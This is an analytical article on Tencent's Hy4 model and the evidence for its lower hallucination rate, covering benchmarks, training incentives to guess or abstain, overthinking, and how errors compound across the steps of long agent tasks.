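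Surge AI's Antidote ranking has more thorough graders. Doctors, lawyers and engineers judge answers to everyday questions and, in the company's words, "check every citation". The ranking appears with others on the page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a group of tests of professional work. In late November the page included the Hy4 preview but not the final model, so it offers some evidence about the preview but cannot confirm the improvement.

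On Antidote, the preview had an Elo rating of 992, and Tencent's older, smaller Hy3 had 1022. On the usual Elo scale, a 30-point lead means that graders would prefer Hy3's answer about 54% of the time. The margins of error overlap slightly (974 to 1009 for the preview and 1007 to 1037 for Hy3). But the preview was far better at long professional tasks, passing 9.3% of the finance test and 6.4% of the healthcare test, compared with 0.5% and 1.2% for Hy3.

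So the preview could do much more work than Hy3, but experts who checked its everyday answers liked them slightly less. That fits Tencent's own hallucination rates of 5.4% for Hy3 and 12.95% for the Hy4 preview, though these came from different tests. The support is weak because Antidote's graders judge whether an answer leaves the user better off, so they could have marked the preview down for bad advice or omissions rather than hallucinations. The contrast is better evidence that ability at long tasks and the quality of everyday answers can vary separately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows this even more clearly, since it came second on Antidote but scored 0.3% on the finance test.

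### Hands-on trials

Reviewers have also tried Hy4 on single tasks and checked the answers themselves. The day after the preview came out, the Chinese technology outlet 光子星球 gave it the three *Three-Body Problem* novels and a technology company's annual report, about 930,000 tokens in all. The reviewer asked for at least five passages where the character Luo Ji mentions the "dark forest", and for a comparison with the report's section on investment strategy. After about nine minutes, the model listed eight passages with their chapters, and the reviewer judged the list accurate.

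This was impressive retrieval, but eight passages are too few to tell us much about a hallucination rate. If each passage independently had a 12.95% chance of being wrong, the model would still get all eight right about 33% of the time. At 7.2%, it would do so about 55% of the time. The novels are also famous, so the model may have already known some of the passages, which would make the task easier than finding eight clauses in an unpublished contract.

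The technology outlet GeekPark's hands-on test of 7 November was closer to the work for which Tencent reported the improvement. The task was to produce a research report and valuation model on optical components, with a ban on invented data. A valuation model is a demanding test because one made-up growth rate can change a company's estimated value even when every formula is correct. A reviewer has to trace each input to a source and separate reported figures from forecasts, which are acceptable if labeled as assumptions.

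The task also differs from ordinary office use because it tests whether Hy4 can avoid inventing data when told not to, and many users would never think to give that instruction. Even a flawless report would be one result on one subject, and it could not show a fall in the hallucination rate without the preview's attempt at the same task.

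## What Tencent changed between the two versions

Tencent described three changes that could have lowered Hy4's hallucination rate: more pre-training, more post-training and an optimisation of how the model searches for information. It did not say how much each one contributed.

### More training

When Tencent released the preview in August, it wrote that there was "real headroom left" in both pre-training and post-training. Dotson reported that the company substantially scaled up both for the final version. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in large amounts of general text. The number of parameters stayed the same, so a larger model cannot explain the improvement.

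More pre-training can help a model recall facts, but only up to a point. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general knowledge, so it has to have read it, preferably more than once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) argued that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Additional text repeats some of those facts but also introduces new ones that appear only once, and it can't include facts that haven't been published yet, such as the profit a company will announce next week.

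Tencent's hallucination figures apparently come from a search test, so the improvement may owe less to better recall of facts than to better interpretation of the pages retrieved. A model trained on more annual reports is less likely to confuse a company's revenue with its profit when both appear on the same page.

Post-training can teach habits that make false statements less likely, such as giving the date of a figure or saying that the sources don't contain the answer. Tencent has not said whether it trained Hy4 in these habits. In a Reddit Q&A on 21 November, its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, and other members of the Hy4 team said they address some problems with better training data and a variety of internal evaluations, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. They also said that Hy4 still had a lot of room for improvement, especially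 in post-training.

### A finance question from search to answer

Tencent gave three aims for its search optimisation: current information, several sources and facts that agree. An invented example shows how each could prevent a hallucination.

An analyst asks whether a shipping company's net debt, which is what it owes minus the cash it holds, has fallen this year. The annual report gives £420 million at the end of December, and the half-year report gives £365 million at the end of June. In September the company agreed to sell a terminal for £60 million, but the buyer has not paid yet. A good answer is that net debt fell by £55 million in the first half of the year and should fall further when the sale goes through.

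| Step | Possible mistake | How the model could avoid it | Did Tencent describe this step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | It assumes that the analyst wants to leave out leases on ships | Ask, or state the choice in the answer | No |
| Find current pages | It stops at the annual report and gives £420 million as the latest figure | Look for a newer report | Yes |
| Combine sources | It compares £420 million without leases with £510 million including leases, and says that debt rose | Use the same definition for both dates | Yes |
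| Check that facts agree | It repeats a news article that has already subtracted the £60 million | Notice the conflict with the half-year report and read the sale announcement | Yes |
| Write the answer and cite sources | It cites the annual report for the June figure | Match every figure to the page it came from | No |

Tencent named only general aims, so the mistakes and remedies in the table do not describe how Hy4 works. The optimisation could be a better search engine, extra training in how to use one, or both.

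The mistake in the first row is an unsupported assumption, the kind of error for which Tencent reported the largest fall. Web search can replace a guess with a published fact, but it can't show which definition of debt the analyst means. If Tencent's test included questions like this, post-training is a more likely reason for the improvement than search.

Checking that sources agree can also miss errors. If ten news sites copy the same wrong figure from one press agency, they will all agree. The model would have to detect that the ten articles share one source, or check the figure against the company's accounts.

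Yao had studied the effect of search on hallucinations before joining Tencent. *ReAct* (2022), which Yao wrote with colleagues, compared a model that alternated between reasoning and looking things up on Wikipedia with the same model reasoning from memory. Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the model's attempts at questions that required combining several facts. Hallucinations caused 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with search. But with search, unhelpful search results caused 23% of failures, and reasoning mistakes caused 47%, compared with 16% from memory.

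These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often the model hallucinated overall, and the model is now very old. But they suggest why a developer would work on search quality. Once a model relies on web pages instead of its memory, poor pages become a major cause of wrong answers.

### Why training can reward guessing

When the web does not contain the answer, the model has to either guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues argued that models learn to guess because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores one point and both wrong answers and abstentions score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get by abstaining.

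A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points and should abstain. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting the threshold and the penalty in the test's instructions, so that a model knows how cautious to be.

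The size of the penalty matters a great deal. For example, a model whose confidence is accurate might be 95% sure of its answers to 600 out of 1,000 questions, 80% sure for 150, 40% sure for another 150 and 10% sure for the last 100.

| Penalty *c* | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 760 | 240 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 750 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 75% | 690 | 60 | 250 |
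| 9 | 90% | 570 | 30 | 400 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 3 prevents 180 wrong answers and loses 70 right ones, which most users would probably accept. Raising it from 3 to 9 prevents only 30 more wrong answers and loses another 120 right ones. The higher penalty might suit a bank that acts on the answers without checking them, but it would annoy someone looking for gift ideas.

The method also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. Kalai and colleagues pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4, whose confidence matched its accuracy closely after pre-training but less closely after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. Training meant to improve a model's answers can therefore make its confidence a worse guide to when it should abstain.

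When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher if only right answers count, but the newer one scores higher if each wrong answer loses 0.05 points. The models differ in many ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it shows that a ranking by accuracy can favour a model that gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

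Tencent has not said how it scores abstentions in training. Its test on open mathematical problems offers some evidence that the final Hy4 doesn't guess freely, at least in mathematics. 凤凰网 reported that the model solved a problem in 26.4% of single attempts. Of the solutions it claimed, 9.5% were wrong. If both figures come from the same attempts, Hy4 claimed a solution in about 29% of them and was wrong in about 3%. Even if a wrong solution lost 9 points and a correct one earned 1, those claims would have scored slightly more on average than abstaining, which would score 0.

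One of the problems, open for 65 years, was whether X-ray data from two points are enough to identify a convex shape. In one of eight attempts, Hy4 settled the question by finding two different shapes with identical data. In the other seven, it said that it had not solved the problem rather than offering a false proof. The comparison did not include the preview, so it is unclear whether this restraint was new in the final version. A gap in its own proof may also be easier for a model to detect than an out-of-date web page.

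Users in the Reddit session pointed out that the team had not published results on familiar tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, a programming test. GPQA and SWE-bench were among the nine tests that Kalai and colleagues found to give no credit for declining to answer. A team that pays less attention to such tests has less reason to train its model to guess. But the team gave a different reason for leaving them out, according to Yicai Global. It said that the tests were old and that scores on them no longer distinguished one model from another.

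### Overthinking and the September update

The preview was known to reason too long and check its own work too much, which is almost the opposite of careless guessing. Overchecking makes a model slow and expensive because every extra check uses tokens, and an agent may also reopen files or repeat searches.

On 7 September Tencent and the WorkBuddy team released an update to all users to address these faults. IT之家 reported that the updated preview needed far fewer rounds to finish a task and used fewer input and output tokens. The work focused on everyday office tasks and tasks shared by several agents, according to *Tencent Hunyuan Updates Hy4 Preview Model to Reduce Token Consumption*, a short Daily News summary of the announcement. Daily News also reported that benchmarks and human grading showed no loss in task performance. This is only partial reassurance about hallucination, because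 a model can complete as many tasks as before while making more false statements. Tencent does not appear to have published hallucination rates from before and after the update.

The update did not solve the problem. Eleven weeks later, someone in the Reddit session asked which behaviour was hardest to improve in post-training, and the team answered "overthinking", according to 字母榜's *姚顺雨拒绝想太久* (2026). The team said it had built Hy4 to be as intelligent as possible, knew the model's reasoning was often too long, and was trying to make it use fewer tokens.

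The final Hy4 still reasons at length, and some of that reasoning probably checks for false statements and catches them. Tencent is therefore less likely to have removed most of the model's checks while lowering its hallucination rate.

### Whether less checking means more hallucinations

Cutting checks can increase hallucinations, depending on which checks the developer cuts. For example, a draft might contain 1,000 claims, 130 of them false. If the model checks each claim against its source, corrects 60% of the false ones and mistakenly changes 1% of the true ones into false ones, about 61 false claims remain.

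If the model then repeats the same check, it will probably misread the same pages in the same way. Suppose it corrects only 10% of the remaining false claims this time and again wrongly changes 1% of the true ones. The number of false claims rises from 61 to 64, so skipping the second check would save time and make the draft more accurate. If the model instead consults a different source and again corrects 60% of the false claims, the number falls to about 34, so skipping that check would leave nearly twice as many errors.

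A developer who wants shorter reasoning therefore has to remove the repetition and keep the useful checks. One way is to subtract a small amount from the model's reward for every token it uses, so that it learns to stop when another check isn't worth the tokens. Shortening the reasoning is riskier when wrong answers aren't penalized, because the model then gains less from each useful check. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, turning it into a right one gains 1 + *c* points, so a check that raises the chance of a right answer by two percentage points is worth 0.02 points when *c* = 0 and 0.08 points when *c* = 3. If the tokens for that check reduce the reward by 0.05 points, the model learns to skip the check when *c* = 0 and keep it when *c* = 3.

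Tencent's smaller model, Hy4 flash, which came out twelve days after Hy4, would be a useful test. The team first trained it on the larger model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning to control the length of its reasoning. 字母榜 reported that, by Tencent's figures, this halved the output tokens needed for a task. On WorkIndex, Tencent's internal test of office tasks, Hy4 scored 51.4 and flash scored 42.1, at about a twentieth of the cost per task. Flash could have scored lower because it is a smaller model or because it reasons less. Its hallucination rates before and after the reinforcement learning would be much more informative, but Tencent does not appear to have published them.

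Between Hy3's preview and its final release, its average time per task in WorkBuddy and other products fell by 34% and the share of tasks it solved rose from 72% to 90%, according to 凤凰网. Its reported hallucination rate fell from 12.5% to 5.4% over the same period. Some of the time saved may have come from faster computers or software, so the shorter times don't prove that Hy3 checked less. Still, the results suggest that a model can become faster and more accurate at the same time.

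### What happened with Hy3

凤凰网 attributed Hy3's improvement between its preview and its final version to better and more extensive post-training, and did not mention more pre-training or a search optimisation. If that account is complete, post-training alone cut Hy3's hallucination rate by more than half, and it could also explain much of the fall in Hy4's rate.

User feedback may have guided that training. In the preview's model card, Tencent wrote that it would "rather ship early and hear what breaks", and that this approach had made Hy3 "substantially better". People who use a model for real work will find errors its developer never thought to test for. For example, an accountant might notice that the model always treats a missing entry as zero, and Tencent could then write training tasks with missing entries. The model card gives no hallucination rates for Hy3, so it doesn't confirm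 the ones 凤凰网 reported.

The Hy4 preview's reported hallucination rate is more than twice that of the finished Hy3, but the tests were probably different. The two rates reported for the preview are nearly three points apart, and a harder set of questions could easily produce the 7.55-point gap between the preview and Hy3.

A real setback is also plausible. Hy4 is a much larger model than Hy3, and Tencent had to pre-train it separately. Behaviors Hy3 learned in post-training, such as responding that a document doesn't contain the answer, would not carry over automatically. Tencent could reuse the training tasks, but it would still have to train the new model on them, and it released the preview less than eight weeks after the final Hy3. Anyone with enough hardware could test this by running the same questions on Hy3, the Hy4 preview and the final Hy4.

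### How to separate the causes

Tencent does not appear to have published an ablation for Hy4's hallucination rate. An ablation removes one change at a time and measures the effect, which is how researchers usually find out which change produced an improvement.

The simplest experiment would test the preview and the final model with both the old and the new search systems. As a hypothetical example, the preview might hallucinate in 12.95% of answers with the old system and 9.5% with the new one, and the final model in 9.5% and 7.2%. The new system would then cut the preview's rate by 3.45 points but the final model's by only 2.3, because better training had already prevented some of the same errors. How much of the fall was due to search would therefore depend on which model was used to measure it.

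If outsiders give both models the same search tool, any difference in the results must come from the models. But they can't easily separate the effects of pre-training and post-training. For the final version, Tencent released the base model, which has had only pre-training, as 凤凰网 reported. For the preview, Tencent listed only the finished model and a compressed copy, so there is no earlier base model to compare.

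Tencent could separate the two, but repeating the pre-training of a model with 770 billion parameters just to answer this question would be extremely expensive. Running the experiment on smaller models would be cheaper. *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (董, 2026) reports that Tencent's team already tests some design choices at several model sizes to see whether the benefit grows or disappears as the model gets larger. One of these choices was how small a share of its experts the model should use for each token.

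Results from small models can be misleading, however. 董 recounted that after *ReAct*, Yao tried to train a 13-billion-parameter model on examples of the method, got very poor results and began to doubt the idea. Yao later concluded that the model's size may have been an important reason for the failure. Similarly, training that works well for teaching Hy4 when to abstain might fail on a small model.

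The effect of search is much easier to measure, because doing so may not require any new training. If the optimisation is part of the search system, Tencent only has to rerun its own test questions on the final model with the old search system.

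## How errors add up when an agent takes many steps

An agent may base its next ten steps on one false answer, so even a modest fall in the error rate at each step could make a long task much more likely to succeed.

### The simplest model of a long task

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step fails with probability *p*, the steps don't affect one another, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance of success is then

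(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 12.95% per step, an agent has an 87% chance of completing one step without an error, a 76% chance of completing two and a 50% chance of completing five. The table gives the chances for both versions of Hy4, using the press-release figures and the second pair.

| Steps | Preview at 12.95% | Hy4 at 7.2% | Preview at 15.76% | Hy4 at 5.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 93% | 84% | 95% |
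| 5 | 50% | 69% | 42% | 76% |
| 10 | 25% | 47% | 18% | 57% |
| 20 | 6% | 22% | 3% | 33% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.02% | 6% |

Based on the press-release figures, the final model is 3.6 times as likely as the preview to complete 20 steps. Its lead is largest at 10 steps, at 22 percentage points, and shrinks to about 2 points by 50 steps because both versions almost always fail. The final model would still be far from reliable, completing two steps only 86% of the time. Succeeding at 90% of 20-step tasks would require an error rate of about 0.5% per step.

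People have drawn opposite conclusions from this kind of arithmetic. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in slides for a 2023 debate, one of which had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.) Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to make a more hopeful point. If a model already gets most steps right, a small further improvement lets it finish much longer tasks. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to *s* is

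ln(*s*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The chance of finishing without an error falls to 50% after 5 steps for the Hy4 preview and about 9 for the final model. Halving the error rate again, to 3.6%, would extend this to about 19 steps. A few percentage points therefore matter, provided that Tencent's percentages can be used as *p*, the error rate per step.

### Where real tasks differ

Tencent's figures apparently describe answers in a search test, and one answer may take several steps. Suppose each took five: search, open a page, find the figure, compare it with another source and write the reply. An agent that takes 20 steps would then produce four answers, and all four would be sound 57% of the time with the preview and 74% with the final model. If Tencent instead counted single claims, and an agent added three claims at each step, the results would be much worse, with 34% of steps going wrong with the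 preview and 20% with the final model.

Many steps in an agent's work are also far easier than a question in a hallucination test. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and add them, all in a single reply. OpenAI's GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers and get the total right at least 80% of the time. By the formula, that is about one failure in 10,000 steps. An agent preparing a market summary will take many routine steps like these and only a few at which it might invent something.

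Some errors are harmless. An agent that gets a company's founding date wrong in a background paragraph may still give good advice about the company's shares. If only one error in four ruins the result, the chance of success over 20 steps is 52% for the preview and 70% for the final model.

Errors also tend to cluster in hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the final model fails at 2% of steps in the easy ones and 12.4% in the hard ones. The average is still 7.2%, but the model now completes 37% of 20-step tasks, instead of the 22% it would complete if every step had the average failure rate, because it completes two-thirds of the easy ones. If the preview fails 1.8 times as often per step in both easy and hard tasks, the preview completes 24%.

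With multi-step answers, harmless errors or clustering, the final model's lead over the preview at 20 steps is 13 to 18 percentage points in these examples, close to the 16 points in the simple model. But the final model is only 1.3 to 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the preview, compared with 3.6 times in the simple model.

### How many errors an agent can catch

If an agent notices and corrects 80% of its errors in time, the chance of success over 20 steps rises from 6% to 59% for the preview and from 22% to 75% for the final model. Checking can therefore matter more than the difference between the two versions. A check that corrected 44% of the preview's errors would make it as likely to succeed as the final model without checking.

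Whether 80% is realistic depends on the errors. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 records of agents at work, covering five subject areas and seven frameworks, which are the programs that connect a model to its tools. People marked the step where each hallucination began and explained its cause. The best model tested found that step 41.1% of the time, but only 11.6% of the time when the hallucination involved tool use.

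The next table uses those two percentages as if they were shares of errors that an agent corrects.

| Share of errors corrected | Preview, 20 steps | Hy4, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 22% |
| 11.6% | 9% | 27% |
| 41.1% | 20% | 42% |
| 80% | 59% | 75% |

The two middle rows are only a rough guide. Finding the exact step where a finished task went wrong is harder than noticing that a total looks odd, and an agent can sometimes fix a result without knowing where the error began. But an agent that finds an error may still fail to correct it.

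Tests that grade only the final answer, such as Vals AI's terminal test, can't show how often this happens. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), from IBM and Columbia University, examines the intermediate steps of agents that work together on industrial tasks. Experts labelled the hallucinations in each record of these steps as one or more of five types, such as factual or procedural. Nearly half of the records with hallucinations contained several types. This may mean that hallucinations cluster, although a long record could also contain several types by chance.

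The IBM and Columbia researchers also looked for warning signs that a program could detect while an agent was working. The best was how clearly the agent justified its actions. Given one record with a hallucination and one without, this signal would identify the one with the hallucination about 91% of the time, compared with about 69% for the best classifier they trained on whole records. A developer building an agent on Hy4 could use such a signal to decide when the agent should stop and ask a person. But the study's judges agreed only moderately well about which steps were hallucinations, so it isn't always clear what the signal should detect.

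*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) splits each agent's output into single claims, inserts false ones and tracks whether later agents repeat, add to or correct them as work passes from one agent to the next. This method would suit a direct comparison of the Hy4 preview and the final model. If someone inserted the same wrong interest rate into both versions' notes, the results would show whether the final model is better at recovering from errors as well as avoiding them.

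### When one error makes the next more likely

The simple model assumes that an error has no effect on later steps. In practice, an agent that has misread a company's revenue may go on to invent a reason why the revenue fell. The second error does not change the chance of a perfect result, because the first has already ruled one out, but it can add a lot of work for whoever has to correct the output.

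Suppose an agent writes a briefing in 20 steps, and its error rate doubles after its first error. The preview would average 4.2 errors per briefing, up from 2.6 if errors had no effect on each other, and the final model would average 2.1, up from 1.4. The final model would therefore save its user about two corrections per briefing rather than about one. A lower starting rate helps more when one error makes others more likely, because the agent has a better chance of completing the early steps without an error.

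Sinha and colleagues found strong evidence of this effect in models that answer without reasoning first. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that result, but the models made almost no errors on the first turn.

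A model's accuracy might fall in a long conversation because of the length itself or because of the model's earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, so length alone was not the problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers called self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which a model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

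The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging for Hy4, because the preview reasons by default, though a company that turned reasoning off to save money might lose some of that protection. Nobody appears to have run the experiment on Hy4, and adding numbers is very different from judging whether a web page is out of date.

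Telling models to recheck earlier work was less effective. Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first but used so many tokens on checking that they ran out of room sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. Like the Hy4 preview, they spent too long on the checks, and they sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in them. Hiding older turns from the model worked better, but this suits only tasks in which the latest result contains everything needed for the next step. An agent comparing two annual reports, for example, still needs the first report when it reads the second.

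To see whether self-conditioning happens in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read failures that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something like it occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. In one WebShop failure, the agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. These estimates are less reliable than the results of the addition experiment because Sinha's team had to judge from short descriptions whether an earlier mistake had caused the later ones.

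### Voting on every step

Another way to stop errors from building up is to ask the model for each step several times and take the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The puzzle has three pegs, and the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

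The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each request covered a single move and included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, and repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If a wrong answer is always the same wrong answer, and each vote is independent, the chance that the right one gets *k* votes ahead first is

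(1 − *p*)ᵏ ÷ [(1 − *p*)ᵏ + *p*ᵏ]

With a voting margin of *k* = 3, the preview's error rate falls from 12.95% to 0.33%, and the final model's falls from 7.2% to 0.05%. Over 20 steps, the preview would succeed 94% of the time and the final model 99%, so voting would shrink the final model's lead from 16 points to about 5. Voting would also at least triple the number of answers the user pays for, and the preview would need more extra votes than the final model because its answers would disagree more often. Over a million steps, the final model would still make about 490 errors, so a task that long would need a larger margin.

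The method works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one and errors differ from run to run. GPT-4.1 mini met both conditions on the puzzle. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Errors are more likely to repeat in web searches. If the top result gives last year's interest rate, ten copies of Hy4 may all report it. Disk moves are also easy to compare, whereas two correct summaries of a contract may not share a sentence.

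Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of around one in 1,000 for short replies but about one in ten for replies longer than roughly 700 tokens. The length was probably a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. A developer using Hy4 could treat replies that are unusually long for the kind of step as a warning sign, but could not simply copy the 700-token limit, because Hy4 often reasons at length even when nothing has gone wrong.

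Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it on a Gemma 3 model in the addition experiments. One likely reason is that Gemma's votes all drew on the same history of earlier answers, so any mistakes in it could skew every vote. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by starting afresh at each move. An office agent could similarly pass a short list of checked facts to the next step instead of its whole conversation, although someone would have to decide which facts that step needs.

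### Whether the risk changes during a task

The experiments with sums and disks use artificial tasks. The research organisation METR provides a larger set of evidence in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which compares how often agents completed tasks with how long people needed for the same work. The tasks covered software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning.

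Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results fit a simple rule in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent's half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate halves each time the task grows by that length. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *n* counting minutes of human work instead of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

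In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed that view after another analysis of METR's data. It used a more flexible formula, in which the success rate on a task of length *t* is

0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*T*)ᵏ

Here *T* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. This *k* is not the number of votes in the previous formula. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

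| Task length | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of *T* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice *T* | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times *T* | 6% | 20% | 31% |

By these estimates, agents do better on long tasks than Ord first thought and worse on short ones. METR's own figures also fit this pattern. METR found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. With a constant risk of failure, it would be only about three times shorter.

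But the curve can fall even when the error rate within each task stays the same. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the final Hy4 gets through the first ten steps of 54% of its tasks, and then through the next ten steps in 68% of those that remain. Its success rate rises because most of the hard tasks have failed by step ten. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't show whether the risk within tasks really falls or the harder tasks just fail earlier. The same curve could even come from tasks in which the risk rises.

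Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a 20-step task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a similar 40-step task is to succeed, since each requires 40 successful steps. In the example, both chances are 23%. If the risk falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because its last 20 steps are safer than its first 20. If the risk rises, the two short runs have the better chance.

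Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising risk. The evidence from the newer release was weaker. Three of five leading models showed a rising risk when Zhao compared runs started at different times, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Runs that failed together for an unrelated reason, such as a faulty server, could also make the risk seem to rise.

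Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Errors may build up during a task, as they did in the addition experiment, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao suggested running the same task at several lengths, several times at each length. For Hy4, that experiment would be more useful than putting 7.2% into a formula, because if its risk of error rises during a task, a rate measured on short questions would understate the risk on long tasks.

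### One assumed number in a share recommendation

In a financial spreadsheet, a single wrong figure can distort many later results even if every later calculation is correct. Researchers at the Chinese electronics company Oppo analysed about 1,000 reports by research agents and found that invented content caused nearly 20% of the errors, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. One system wrote that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, a figure that no public source gives. At that rate, £1,000 would grow to about £196,000 over the 20 years.

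A wrong number that looks ordinary is harder to catch than an implausible return, which might make a reader suspicious. Suppose an agent has to decide whether a fund should buy shares in a bakery chain at £5.00 each. The chain has 100 million shares and annual sales of £400 million, up 9% on the year before. Five percentage points of that growth came from buying a rival, and only four came from the existing shops. The agent misses this and assumes sales will grow by 9% a year for the next five years.

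It then estimates what the company is worth. It takes profit to be 10% of sales, values the company in five years' time at 15 times its annual profit, and reduces that value by 10% a year to get a price for today. If sales grow at a rate *g*, each share is worth, in pounds,

400 × (1 + *g*)⁵ × 0.10 × 15 ÷ 1.10⁵ ÷ 100

With growth of 9%, the answer is £5.73 and the agent recommends buying, but with growth of 4%, the answer is £4.53 and the fund should not buy.

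| Step | What the agent produces | Possible check | What the check finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the annual report | Sales rose by 9% | Read the note on acquisitions | Existing shops contributed only 4% |
| Fill in the spreadsheet | Growth of 9% a year | Ask for a source for every input | No source supports 9% for five years |
| Calculate future sales | £615 million in year five | Recalculate the formulas | No error |
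| Value the shares | £5.73 each | Try other growth rates | Below about 6%, the advice changes |
| Write the recommendation | "The company expects 9% growth" | Match each claim to a source | The company made no such forecast |

The 9% in the spreadsheet is an unsupported assumption. It becomes a hallucination when the agent presents it in the recommendation as the company's own forecast. If the other 19 claims in the recommendation are true, a grader who counts claims would report a hallucination rate of 5%, even though the advice is wrong.

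The best place to catch the error is in the list of inputs, before anything depends on it. Recalculating the formulas would not catch it, and a second run might repeat it if it relied on the same headline figure. Trying other growth rates would not reveal that 9% is wrong, but it would show the analyst that this is the number to check.

For this kind of work, the reported fall from 23.1% to 5.6% in errors from unsupported assumptions may matter more than the fall in the hallucination rate. If those percentages applied separately to each of ten inputs, the chance that all ten were free of such errors would rise from 7% to 56%. Tencent has not said what the percentages are shares of, so this is only an illustration. Even at 56%, nearly half of the valuations would contain at least one bad input. If the agent listed its ten inputs on one page with a source beside each, an analyst could quickly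 spot an input without a source, such as the growth rate.
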